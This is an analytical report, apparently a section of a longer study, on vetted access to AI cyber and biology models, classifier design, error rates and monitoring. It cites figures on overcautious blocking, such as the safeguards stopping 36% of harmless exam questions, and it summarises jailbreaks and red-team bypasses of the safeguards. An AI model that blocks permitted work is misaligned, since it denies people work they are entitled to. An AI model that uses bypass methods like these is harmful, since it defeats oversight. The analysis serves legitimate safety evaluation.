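A developer can avoid some of this vetting by selling what the model produces instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who can only receive a patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to do so.

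Since 21 August, Anthropic has applied this idea in Claude Security, a product for its enterprise customers. A user selects a collection of the company's code, and Mythos scans it for flaws. For each flaw, the user gets a standard category, ratings of severity and confidence, and a suggested fix, which a person must approve before anyone applies it. The user cannot type instructions to Mythos. If the user wants help applying the fix, it comes from a model the company already has access to. Customers used an earlier version, which ran on the public model Opus 4.8, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

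Some risk remains despite the limit on output, because a list of flaws ranked by severity would also help an attacker who had stolen a company's code or who scanned open-source code. The attacker would still have to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Claude Security does not offer Mythos for that step.

Claude Security would be more useful to the manufacturers of scanners and drug pumps than to hospitals, which buy most of their software and rarely have the code for these devices. Hospitals are more likely to benefit from Anthropic's plan to put Mythos inside security products that they already use. Such a product might use Mythos to investigate an alert and show hospital staff only the conclusion. By December, Anthropic was accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt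 it. OpenAI has a similar partner programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cloudflare and Cisco as examples of companies that can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own services.

### Separating abilities inside a model

In all these programmes, the vetted and unvetted versions of a model contain the same knowledge. The safeguards around Fable 5.2 stop most people from reaching some of that knowledge, but a successful jailbreak can get past them. A developer could avoid this by training a separate model for each group of users and leaving virology out of the training data for most of the models. However, five groups would need five training runs, which is too expensive for the largest models.

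Wybitul proposed in 2025 to build the access check into the model. A developer would add a small *expert module* for each sensitive subject and train it only on examples from that subject. A gate in the network would learn to switch the module on whenever an answer needed it. For example, if a user asked which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, the virology gate would open as the model began to answer. This would prompt an outside system to look up the user's credentials and stop the answer if the user had no confirmed affiliation with a research institution.

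The gate would serve as a classifier that has the same knowledge as the model, whereas a separate request classifier may miss things because it lacks some of that knowledge. Wybitul also wants developers to publish which credentials each subject requires, so that people can obtain them in advance. The proposal is theoretical, and Wybitul did not test the gates.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built and tested a related design called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of them work at the company AE Studio and two at Anthropic. With GRAM, the developer decides beforehand which modules each user's copy of the model will include, rather than having a gate open during an answer.

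A language model passes each piece of text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block that does much of the processing. GRAM keeps this core block and adds a smaller one for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

output = core(x) + m₂·E₂(x) + m₃·E₃(x) + …

where x is the layer's input, E₂ and E₃ are the added modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

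A model learns by predicting text and then adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. GRAM controls which parameters adjust. In the main experiment, with a model of 800 million parameters, training worked as follows:

- On ordinary text, the core learned every time. In 20% of batches one randomly chosen module was also on and learned too, so that the core would work well with or without modules.
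- On text about a sensitive subject, the core and that subject's module were both on. The module learned every time, but the core learned only half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collected in the module.

The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The model trained on 16 billion tokens (word fragments) of ordinary text and about 40 million tokens on each subject.

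To measure how much of a subject a model had lost, the researchers compared it with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to predict the subject equally well ÷ all the training it received

A ratio of 1 means no loss of ability, and a ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. In a preliminary test on children's stories, with a model of 26 million parameters, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately trained models. On one topic it was meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separately trained models scored 0.65.

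In the 800-million-parameter experiment, GRAM again came close to the separately trained models, with a fifth of their total training compute. Roland and colleagues then simulated an attack by training the models further on 512 passages to restore the missing subjects. GRAM resisted this about as well as the separately trained models did. A method that made a finished model unlearn the subjects did much worse, because the extra training reversed most of its effect. Users can have any combination of modules, so one training run with four modules produces 16 versions of the model.

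GRAM's advantage was clearest when half of the training data had no subject labels, which could easily happen with text collected from the internet. Its average ratio on the subjects it was meant to lose was 0.60. Models trained on filtered data averaged 0.85, because unlabelled virology papers had remained in their general training data. The researchers suspect that once a module starts to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

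A model with a ratio of 0.60 still has some knowledge of the subject, although part of that ratio reflects general language skill that no method would remove. The separation improved as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but leading models are far larger. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model had an anomalous score on virology. Nobody knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not how much they could help with a laboratory task.

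GRAM also separates knowledge by subject, not by purpose, so the developer would still have to decide whom to trust with the virology module.

### Why defenders come first

In cybersecurity, both companies give defenders access first. Security researchers call this *differential access*, which means arranging access to a powerful model so that defenders benefit more than attackers.

The argument for vetted access depends on repairs lasting. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The maintainers fixed it, and anyone who installs the fix is safe from that attack whichever model the attacker has. Withholding Mythos only delays attackers until they find a substitute, but defenders can use the delay to make permanent improvements. It makes sense to start with the makers of operating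 systems and browsers, since one repair there protects millions of people.

Anthropic expected the delay to be short. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months (quoted in Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*). Two months later, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its highest cyber threshold.

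Models also now find flaws faster than defenders can verify, disclose and patch them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. If defenders discover 1,000 serious flaws and can repair 100 a month, a six-month head start leaves 400 unrepaired. Doubling the rate of repair would reduce that number to zero, while doubling the number of people searching would not change it. This is a good reason to give early access to organisations that maintain software, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone who tests software for a living.

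### Unfair exclusion

Deciding who gets early access to a model also influences which companies prosper. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that competitive advantage in security used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. Two of the first Glasswing partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products in competition with firms that had to wait. OpenAI replies that a contract or purchase does not guarantee admission to Daybreak. That prevents companies from simply buying access, but OpenAI still decides who gets it. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run work like Glasswing, but it still makes the decisions about its own tiers, with the US government involved at the top.

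Critics can fairly object that applicants don't know the standard they have to meet. OpenAI says it considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but doesn't explain how it weighs them. Anthropic has become more specific. For Red Team Access, it lists the evidence it accepts from each type of applicant, including named certifications, but says that meeting a description does not guarantee approval. Some vagueness may be useful, because an impostor could use precise rules to work out what to forge. This is a weaker reason not to allow appeals, since a reviewer outside the original team could consider a complaint without publishing anything.

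Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that large companies rely on, and they have no compliance department. Individuals can apply for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, and Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects. But neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers exploit development, so an independent researcher who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous may have to join a company first.

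Access for foreign applicants depends partly on the US government. Glasswing has members in more than 15 countries, but Anthropic reviews new applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. After the June order, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to US organisations that the government had approved. In all tiers, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. OpenAI is also tightening access for high-risk organisations and jurisdictions, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. These concerns are reasonable, but a hospital in a country with intrusive laws cannot change those laws and faces the same criminals as a US hospital.

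### Stolen accounts and insiders

A thief who takes over a vetted account gets the owner's privileges without passing any checks. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, a small device that a criminal can't copy by tricking someone into typing a password. Existing users had until 1 October to comply. OpenAI also disables passwords and ordinary email recovery on these accounts, so a user who loses every key may lose the account. Yubico, which sells such keys, welcomed the rule. Anthropic's API keys are replaced every week, which limits how long a stolen one works, and its higher tiers don't allow API keys at all.

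Some of Anthropic's other conditions are harder to enforce. Its systems can reject a key that is too old, but for background checks on staff it asks the organisation to attest that it does them. A careless organisation could do the checks badly and still attest to them.

A dishonest employee is harder to stop than a thief, because the employee really is the person the organisation vetted. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 people per organisation reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Suppose 1,000 organisations each give access to 50 people, and one person in 10,000 would misuse it. About five people would then be misusers, all with genuine identities and plausible jobs, and their requests might look like ordinary security work. Further identity checks would not expose them, so the developer has to detect them from what they ask the model to do.

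## How do filters and monitoring judge use, and how often are they wrong?

A developer's staff cannot read millions of conversations as they happen, so developers screen each exchange with a request classifier and run other automated systems over stored records to look for patterns. Both kinds of system make mistakes, and the published error figures are easy to misread.

### From written rules to a score

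A developer first writes down what the classifier should block. Anthropic calls its rules a constitution, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at the company, introduced the method. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published an outline of its rules for cybersecurity, which sort requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifier should block all of them.
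- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits and testing whether a network can be broken into, are everyday work for security professionals but closely resemble attacks. Fable 5 should block these too.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, mostly serve defence. Anthropic expects to allow many of them but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, patching and reading security logs, should get through.

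Under its rules, Fable 5 was also supposed to help find software flaws that other widely available models could find, but not flaws that only it could find. That makes sense as a policy on uplift, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows before a search starts which flaws it will find.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a distinction that is easier to recognise. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, the form that computers run and that attackers can more easily get. Anthropic lists taking malware apart as a benign use, but malware usually arrives as a compiled program, so the classifier has to tell this work apart from searching a compiled program for flaws. This may be one reason Anthropic warns defenders that its classifiers can interrupt malware analysis.

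The developer then turns the rules into training examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a language model writes many requests and answers that the rules forbid or allow. The researchers vary these examples and add a lot of ordinary harmless text, so that the classifier also learns what not to flag. For its newer cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with a collection of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

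This method lets a developer change the rules and generate new examples to match. Anthropic did this for biology before its August 2026 update. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

The trained classifier gives each exchange a score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that does this in two stages to save computing power. The first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula that uses numbers from inside the model. As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight that it learned in training, and adds up the results:

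z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. A higher z means the exchange looks more harmful, and the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) converts z into a probability. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. The probe uses a running average over recent tokens so that one alarming word does not stop an answer.

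If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless to a system that has not seen the question. The final score combines the two:

final z = 0.55 × probe z + 0.45 × classifier z

Suppose a probe gives a student's question about how vaccines work a score of 2, which by itself would mean an 88% probability of harm. The second classifier classifies the question as ordinary and gives it −3. The final score is −0.25, which means a 44% probability of harm.

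In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, but the full system flagged only 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of what the probe sent it. Fable 5.1's cyber filter has the same structure. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two tiers for biology, although its first tier checks only whether the subject is biology.

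### The cut-off and the safety margin

A score does nothing until the developer chooses a cut-off above which the system stops the answer. On most interfaces, Fable then falls back to an Opus model. No cut-off removes all errors unless the classifier scores every harmful request above every harmless one. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, with two possible cut-offs:

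| Cut-off | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 | 2% | 90% | 82% |
| 20% | 150 of 1,000 | 99 of 100 | 15% | 99% | 40% |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks. *Recall* is the share of harmful requests that it blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share that it misses, here 10% or 1%. *Precision* is the share of blocked requests that were harmful. It would be far lower in live traffic, where misuse is much rarer than in this example. The student's question, at 44%, would get through with the first cut-off but not the second.

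In most of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's cut-off so that it blocked 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. Using the same block rate makes the comparison between classifiers fair, but an average over all conversations can hide a heavy burden on a few people. If one conversation in 200 is about biology, and all of the blocks fall on those, an overall rate of 0.1% means that one in five biology conversations is blocked. The researchers noticed a problem of this kind with their probe, which did almost as well against attacks as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

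Anthropic deliberately set a low cut-off for blocking requests to Fable 5, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The requests between that cut-off and the point where real danger begins make up the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this margin as much larger than in any earlier launch.

Anthropic blocks some requests as a precaution. This margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores too low, and it limits the damage from jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may lower a request's score only slightly, so the requests it gets past the filter are mostly ones blocked as a precaution. Anthropic says the bypass that led to the US order of 12 June was of this kind. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found.

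Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to stop that bypass, and reported that it did so in over 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Widening a filter to catch a borderline case also blocks ordinary work that resembles it, even when the borderline case was not very dangerous.

### Evidence from an account's history

A classifier that sees only one exchange can't use evidence that builds up across a user's requests. Suppose attackers make a certain kind of request five times as often as defenders do. One such request is weak evidence of an attack. But if an account makes six, and each is independent of the others, an attacker is 5⁶, or 15,625, times as likely as a defender to produce that history. The chance that the account belongs to an attacker also depends on how rare attackers are among users.

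In practice, a user's suspicious requests are not independent of each other. A professional hired to test a bank's defences will make many in the same week, all for one innocent reason, so counting them exaggerates the evidence. Monitoring works better when it finds signs that the innocent reason would not explain, such as a login from an unusual place or the same unusual task appearing in several supposedly unrelated accounts.

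Some misuse, such as espionage and data-extortion campaigns, may become visible only across many requests, so a developer has to keep records to detect it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for the 30-day retention that began with Fable 5. Anthropic already kept ordinary consumers' conversations, so the new rule affected organisations with zero data retention, under which Anthropic had stored none of their prompts or answers. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, for example when an automated system flags them. Anthropic logs each access, and the reviewers cannot alter the log. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

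Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative in September 2026 that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

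This should work well against thieves and dishonest employees, because the customer wants to catch them too. It would work less well if the organisation itself were misusing the model, since the warning would go to the people responsible. In its announcement, Anthropic does not say whether the system can link activity across customers, which it would need to do to catch an attacker who uses accounts at several companies.

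Competition may have influenced the change. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, it came a month after OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic has exempted some customers from retention until the new system is ready, temporarily giving up much of the evidence that the rule was meant to provide about their use.

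OpenAI also changes how the model responds based on what it learns about a user. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A separate safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations, and OpenAI has tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence, where no single message may reveal what the person intends. Adjusting responses to the user is more precise than setting one limit for everybody, but a user flagged by mistake may get worse answers on many subjects.

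### The published error rates

Developers publish several kinds of figures about their filters, but most are not strictly error rates. The last row of this table comes from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned, undated test by someone outside Anthropic.

| Source and system | What the figure counts | Traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers*, weapons filter | Queries refused, rightly or wrongly | Live Claude traffic | 0.38% |
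| Cunningham and colleagues, rebuilt version of the 2025 design | Queries refused, rightly or wrongly | Live Claude traffic | 0.073% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | Queries flagged, rightly or wrongly | Live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 | 0.05% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, probe alone | Attacks that succeeded | About 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts | About 1.4% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 at launch | Sessions with a fallback, rightly or wrongly | Early use, all subjects | Under 5% |
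| Anthropic, Fable 5 in August | Change in biology fallbacks | Anthropic's own tests across its products | About 85% fewer |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Change in cyber interventions per session | Claude Code, its programming tool | About 60% fewer |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Harmful cyber examples flagged (recall) | Test examples | Top of the scale |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Searches for flaws in source code blocked | Traffic that Anthropic's probes had picked out | Fewer than Fable 5, about the same as Opus 5 |
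| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Defensive coding tasks blocked | Opus 4.7 and 4.8 sessions that a language model graded as purely defensive | Fewer than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 without classifiers | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | Test prompts on 16 subjects in seven languages | 5.3% through the API, 0.5% on claude.ai |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 without classifiers | Harmless requests refused | Test prompts on the same subjects | 0% through the API, 0.3% on claude.ai |
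| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | Harmless exam questions blocked | 120 multiple-choice questions | 36% |

Most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% across the first three rows did not come from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt a 2025-type system, it refused 0.073% of live queries, so the redesign, at 0.05%, reduced refusals by about a third. Two intermediate versions refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main advantages are that it is much cheaper to run and did better against attacks. These filters covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable's rates are much higher mainly because its classifiers cover much more.

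The two rows on Fable 5.1 without classifiers measure the effect of the model's training alone. The model almost never refuses a harmless request by itself, so the classifiers must cause nearly all of the unnecessary blocks that Fable users see.

None of the figures is a false-negative rate for live traffic. To estimate one, a developer would have to look for misuse in a sample of the exchanges that its classifier let through. The sample would have to be very large because misuse is rare, and reviewers would have to judge the same ambiguous requests that the classifier misclassified.

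The best evidence on missed cyber requests is Fable 5.1's recall test, but Anthropic says the model's classifiers "fully saturate" it, so it can no longer measure how often they fail. For the test of searches for flaws, Anthropic drew its sample from traffic that its own probes had picked out, so the test could not include requests that the probes missed.

Even less is public about biology, where missing a dangerous request could do the most harm. Anthropic said when it announced the August update that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful requests and dual-use research, but it gave no figure. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much more often biology questions now get through, but not whether the classifier also misses more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's descriptions of its two account-monitoring systems include no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how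 many misusers the systems catch or how many innocent customers they flag.

OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks without the classifiers it uses in production, so the results apply only to the model's trained refusals. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also warned that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity as cyber misuse.

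### What the Fable figures mean

The "under 5% of sessions" figure counts every fallback, including those that stopped somebody from writing ransomware, so it isn't a false-positive rate, and the share of sessions with a mistaken block was lower. The figure also averages over everyone who used Fable 5, and most people never mention viruses or exploits. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 sessions concern biology or security, and that 40 of those, and no others, trigger a fallback. The overall rate is 4%, but people who work in those fields hit a fallback in 80% of their sessions. Sessions also range from one question to several hours of programming, so a rate per session can't be converted into a rate per request.

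In August, Anthropic reported that an update had reduced biology fallbacks by 85% in its own tests, but it did not report how many fallbacks before or after the update were mistakes. In September, it described the result more narrowly, saying that classifiers fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The August description would also include requests from professional researchers, which Fable still sends to an Opus model. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from a classifier that distinguishes requests better, which reduces false positives without reducing safety, and how much came from a narrower safety margin, which gives up some protection.

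Anthropic also described the cyber improvement in Fable 5.1 in two ways. Its announcement refers to 60% fewer false positives in one passage and to about 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users in another. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the second version, which is the safer reading.

Part of the reduction came from the rule change that allowed searches of source code for flaws. Suppose 35 of every 100 interventions had been for such searches. Allowing them would eliminate those 35 without making the classifier more accurate, and only the other 25 eliminated would come from improved accuracy. Anthropic has not published the actual split. It compares the new rate with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If these are the stricter safeguards from July, some of the improvement only reversed the increase in false alarms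 that those safeguards had caused.

Defenders still benefit from the change because they get fewer interruptions, whatever the reason, but it doesn't show that the classifier makes 60% fewer mistakes. Anthropic also gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, and expects the model's safeguards to trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

### What users and outside testers found

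A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US, a technology news site, took Anthropic's 5% figure for a false-positive rate and found that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often than that. Routine terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, frequently caused a fallback. This complaint is compatible with Anthropic's figure because Anthropic counted sessions on every subject, while the practitioner was testing security prompts.

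*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* provides actual counts. The tester took 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and put them to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code. Fable 5's safeguards blocked this many:

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
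| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards and not from anything unusual about the questions. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The tester saw an error message instead of a fallback, and in automated work one error can stop a whole chain of tasks.

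The overall block rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Half of the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, and the safeguards blocked 72% of those and none of the rest. Comparisons between subjects are rough because each had only 15 questions. High-school biology and virology differ by four blocked questions, which could be chance. A classifier that blocks one security question in ten would still have about a one-in-five chance of blocking none of 15.

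Still, the results fit the subject-wide block on biology in place at Fable 5's launch, since a classifier that blocks by subject would treat questions about giraffes and viruses alike. The security result is more informative because Fable 5 answered textbook questions while some practitioners were having prompts for their work blocked. This suggests that the cyber classifier reacts mainly to practical tasks. The test has no results from after the August update, which was meant to let this kind of schoolwork through.

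### Tests against deliberate attack

Ordinary error rates are a poor measure of how well a filter stops people who are trying to get past it. To test this, developers pay people to look for jailbreaks, especially *universal jailbreaks*, which work on most of the harmful requests in a subject.

Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to get detailed answers to eight questions related to weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than five of the questions.

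| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no attack that worked on all eight questions. The trend is encouraging, but the last figure rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found about four, so the low count could be partly luck. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though it took substantial effort.

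A successful jailbreak may also leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks of a type that had worked against the 2025 design. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. An attacker who needs expert help would lose much of the benefit, although the difference between the two results suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

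Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, the institute had extended it to harmful actions with several steps, but it did not complete a long attack from beginning to end. The institute cautioned that these were interim results from a short test and that the times should not be compared with those for other models. Still, the results show that many hours without success in a bounty programme do not guarantee that a small expert team will fail.

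For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results from three outside companies:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that required an exploit for a known flaw. Its testers never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They did end up with one in four sessions in which they also used a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
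- Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It succeeded with two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

Anthropic summarizes this evidence by saying it has found no jailbreak of "critical severity", which is a much narrower claim than having found no jailbreak at all. On Anthropic's proposed scale, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion can outweigh the rest. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw, which affected software around the world, would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. It would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

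## When is it better to block a whole subject than to judge each request?

When misuse is rare, most of the requests that a classifier blocks are harmless, even if the classifier is accurate. Blocking the whole subject makes the harmless share even larger, but it also stops the harmful requests that a classifier would miss. Whether stopping those few requests justifies blocking more harmless ones depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

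Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 biology requests and 10 of them are harmful. A request classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones.

### How many blocks are correct

On average the classifier stops 9.5 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 0.19% of its blocks are correct. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

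P(harmful, given a block) = P(block, given harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ P(block)

= (0.95 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.005 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0019

The denominator is the sum of correct and mistaken blocks. A block is strong evidence of misuse because it multiplies the odds by 190 (0.95 ÷ 0.005). But the odds started at 1 to 99,999, so they rise to only about 1 to 526.

Ignoring those starting odds is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the idea to software that detects break-ins on computer networks, and argued that the false alarm rate is its limiting factor. The same is true here, because catching all 10 harmful requests would raise the share of correct blocks only from 0.19% to 0.20%, while halving the false alarms would double that share. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier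 could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 105,000.

The problem is milder when misuse is more common. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial filter for harmful text such as scams and bullying. In the three categories where the filter produced any false positives, 18–36% of its flags would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. But real false-positive rates can be much higher than 0.5%. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 refused about a third of the legitimate questions in one biology benchmark.

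This classifier wrongly blocks 526 requests for each harmful request it stops, so 99.8% of its blocks are mistakes. It is still worth using if a harmful request does more than 526 times the damage of a wrongful block. But its blocks would be a bad basis for closing accounts or calling the police.

### Three policies compared

A subject-wide block stops all 10 harmful requests and all 999,990 harmless ones, or about 100,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. But the classifier would already have stopped 9.5 of the 10, so replacing it with the block stops only another 0.5 harmful requests, along with about 995,000 more harmless ones. The change is worthwhile only if one harmful request does at least about 2 million times as much damage as wrongly blocking one harmless request.

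The developer could also block the subject for the public and exempt vetted users, as Anthropic and OpenAI partly do for biologists. Suppose vetting admits 60% of legitimate demand and 1% of harmful demand.

| Policy | Harmful requests stopped, of 10 | Harmless requests blocked | Best of the three when a harmful request does this many times the damage of a wrongful block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 9.5 | 5,000 | 526 to 987,000 |
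| Subject-wide block with vetted users exempt | 9.9 | 400,000 | 987,000 to 6 million |
| Subject-wide block for everyone | 10 | 999,990 | Over 6 million |

Once vetting is available, vetted access beats both of the other policies at the break-even ratio of 2 million, so the choice no longer depends on that figure. The developer can also keep the classifier running on vetted users. That would wrongly block another 3,000 requests but stop most of the harmful ones that got past the vetting, leaving 0.005 per million. A total block would then be better only if a harmful request did more than about 119 million times the damage of a wrongful block. This assumes that impostors who can fool the vetting are no better than anyone else at fooling the classifier, which is probably too optimistic.

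These results depend heavily on how well the vetting works. If it let through more than 5% of harmful requests, a subject-wide block that exempted vetted users from all screening would stop fewer harmful requests than the classifier does, while blocking 80 times as many harmless ones. The example also assumes that the subject-wide block misses no harmful requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology, so a model may refuse a routine task that contains alarming words and miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. If the subject-wide block missed just 1% of harmful requests, its break-even against the classifier would rise from 2 million to about 2.5 million.

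### The break-even rule

For a group of requests that a developer blocks outright, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff reduces to a simpler rule. Block the group when

p × u × H > (1 − p) × V

Here p is the chance that a request in the group is harmful, u is the uplift (the increase in the attacker's chance of success), and H is the damage if the attack succeeds. V is the value a harmless user loses when the developer blocks a request.

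The developer should apply the rule separately to each group of requests it can distinguish. In the example, the classifier lets through 0.5 harmful requests among about 995,000 harmless ones, so p for that group is about 1 in 2 million. This is why the harm must be so large to justify blocking the group.

If a wrongful block costs a user $5, blocking the whole subject is worthwhile only if the expected damage from each harmful answer exceeds about $10 million. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would do $1 trillion of damage if each life is valued at $10 million. Blocking would then be worthwhile if each harmful answer raised the chance of such an epidemic by more than 1 in 100,000.

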